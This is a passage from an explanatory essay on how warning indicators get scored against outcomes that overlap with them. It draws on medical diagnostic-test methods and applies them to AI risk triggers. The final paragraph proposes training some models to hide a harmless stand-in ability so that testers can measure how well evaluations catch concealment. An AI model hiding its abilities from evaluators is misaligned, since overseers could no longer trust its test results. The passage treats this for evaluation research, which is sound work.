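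Two reviews used the 2019 question to assess machine-learning models. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2021) covered all medical fields, while *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning* covered cancer. Each assessed 152 newly developed models.

| Were predictors excluded from the outcome? | All medical fields | Cancer |
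|---|---|---|
| Yes or probably yes | 59% | 77% |
| No or probably no | 5% | 4% |
| Not enough information | 36% | 19% |

Roughly one model in twenty clearly failed. If every study with too little information had also failed, the rates would be 41% and 23%. The cancer studies may have been clearer because about a third of them used objective outcomes such as death.

The question also requires judgement. *Prediction models for major adverse cardiovascular events after percutaneous coronary intervention*, a review of models for patients who have had a heart artery opened, lists five studies that failed to exclude predictors from the outcome. In some cases, the outcome included heart failure and the predictors included the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Doctors use that measurement both to diagnose heart failure and to tell how weak the heart already is, so reviewers could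 reasonably disagree about how much the overlap matters. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* draws on 139 reviews and reports low agreement between people using PROBAST.

The checklists are better for finding components shared by the indicator and the outcome than for finding indicators that reflect people's responses to the danger. None of the 18 PROBAST+AI questions about evaluating a model directly covers whether the model's warning came before anyone had acted on the danger.

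### When the indicator belongs in the definition

Sometimes the indicator is part of the event definition because it is the best evidence available, as with troponin and heart attacks. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews the methods medical researchers use when they have no perfect standard.

A composite reference standard combines several imperfect tests by a rule fixed in advance and leaves out the test under study. This avoids incorporation, but it works well only if the remaining tests identify the condition reliably and don't make the same errors as the test under study. In the earlier pancreatitis example, leaving a perfect enzyme test out of the definition lowered its measured sensitivity to 50%, entirely because of errors in the other two features.

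Comparing studies with different shares of ill patients can sometimes reveal that the standard used to diagnose them makes mistakes. Suppose the standard detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, while the test under study has a true sensitivity and specificity of 85% and its mistakes are unrelated to the standard's. If half the patients are ill, the test's measured sensitivity is about 81%. If only a tenth are ill, it is about 60%, because healthy people then make up over a third of those the standard labels ill. Lu and colleagues simulated 10,000 studies and found a correlation of about 0.86 between measured sensitivity and the measured share of ill patients when the standard was imperfect, and almost none when it was perfect. Such a correlation isn't conclusive, because differences between the patients in each study can also produce it.

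The next option is a panel of experts who don't see the indicator. Reitsma and colleagues describe a study of MRI scans for multiple sclerosis in which the panel based its diagnoses partly on the scans. Hiding the scans would remove the overlap if the experts could still make sound diagnoses and nothing else in the records revealed the scan results. Both conditions are doubtful in a disease where doctors rely heavily on scans. A useful compromise is for the panel to record each diagnosis before seeing the scan, then revise it afterwards if needed. The number of changed diagnoses shows how much the panel's judgment depends on the scan.

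Latent-class models do without a standard altogether. They treat the true condition as unobserved and estimate the accuracy of several tests from how often the tests agree. The simplest version assumes that the tests' mistakes are unrelated once the true condition is known. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their correlations with the condition. With three tests, this gives

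ρ₁ = √(r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃)

where ρ₁ is the first test's correlation with the condition and r₁₂, r₁₃ and r₂₃ are the correlations between pairs of tests.

Suppose each of the three tests has a true correlation of 0.6 with the condition. If their errors are independent, each pair should correlate at 0.36. But suppose the first two tests share a source of error, which raises their correlation with each other to 0.64. The formula then gives 0.8 for both of them and 0.45 for the third, overestimating the accuracy of the two tests with shared errors and underestimating that of the only independent test.

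Researchers may not be able to detect the mistake from the data. Three yes/no tests give eight possible patterns of results and therefore seven independent frequencies. The simplest model uses all seven to estimate how common the condition is and the sensitivity and specificity of each test, so none are left to check its assumption that the tests' errors are unrelated. More complex models allow for related errors, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different assumptions all fitted the data well and gave different accuracy estimates. Lu and colleagues used latent-class models to remove the false correlations from their simulated studies, but they knew how the data had been generated, and researchers studying real patients don't.

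The two-stage panel is probably the safest first choice of the three methods for a trigger, because its assumptions are the easiest to inspect. A latent-class model is more useful for checking how much the answer depends on assumptions.

### Rules for designing a trigger

A regulator or company can prevent much of this circularity before collecting data. The first rule is to keep the trigger separate from the outcome used to score it. The trigger can use any evidence that seems helpful, including test scores and staff suspicions. The outcome needs its own written definition, and the people who decide whether it has occurred shouldn't see the trigger's readings.

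When it makes each decision, the organisation should also record the score, the other evidence, who decided and what they believed. A later researcher can then exclude the decisions that rested on the score alone. Anthropic separated its belief from its action in this way when it published a sabotage report on a model it judged to be below the threshold.

The log should include the probability of harm that the decision-makers expected if they did nothing. Suppose the company in the example restricts 40 models after alarms, having written down a 12% chance of a break-in for each. Without restrictions, it would expect about five break-ins. If only one happens, luck is an unlikely explanation, because the chance of so few is about 4% if the cases are independent. But the company still can't tell whether the restrictions worked or its estimates were too high. If the possible harm is small enough,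 it could find out by randomly choosing which borderline models to restrict at once and which to monitor more closely first.

A trigger can be cautious, but its firing shouldn't count as a successful forecast. A simple way to avoid this is to label each alarm as confirmed, refuted or unresolved. If 4 of 30 alarms are confirmed, 10 refuted and 16 unresolved, the positive predictive value is between 13% and 67%. Publishing that range, rather than claiming that all 30 alarms averted danger, avoids counting precautions as successes.

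Finally, evaluators should re-examine a random sample of the cases that the trigger cleared. Medical researchers have learned this from discrepancy analysis, which gives a further test only to patients whose results on the new test and the standard disagree. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that experts generally advise against the method because its estimates are biased. It misses the errors that both tests make, because patients whose results agree aren't tested further. Some newer versions also give the further test to a sample of these patients, but it isn't yet clear whether this removes enough of the bias.

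### When the harm is too rare to score

These rules assume there will eventually be outcomes to count. A critic could object that the most important AI triggers concern catastrophes that have never happened and that nobody would allow to happen just to gather data. Requiring independent outcomes would then rule out every trigger, including the good ones.

Nobody can calculate a warning trigger's sensitivity for a catastrophe that has never happened, and a record without catastrophes is only weak evidence of safety. If 300 models pass a warning test and none causes a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on the risk is still about 1% per model (since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%), which is far too high to be reassuring. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 models without a catastrophe.

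Reviewers can check for circularity without data on disasters by tracing the indicator's definition, which will show whether a developer plans to confirm a test result with the same test. They can also gather evidence from lesser harms, such as confirmed break-ins, which are more common and which outsiders can score. Laboratory trials can measure whether people complete harmless versions of dangerous tasks. Both kinds of evidence are useful only if success at the lesser task helps predict the greater harm, which becomes less likely as the two become less alike. For example, a model that can break into a poorly protected company may be unable to shut down a power grid.

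Developers can also plant known cases. They could train some models to have a harmless stand-in for the dangerous ability, such as exploiting a flaw that exists only in practice software, and train some of these models to hide it. Testers who don't know which models these are would then run the usual warning tests. The share of planted cases they catch would measure the tests' sensitivity, and a developer could create the few dozen cases needed to estimate it. However, an ability deliberately trained into a model may be easier or harder to find than one that emerged in ordinary training, so a test that catches every planted case could still miss the real ones.
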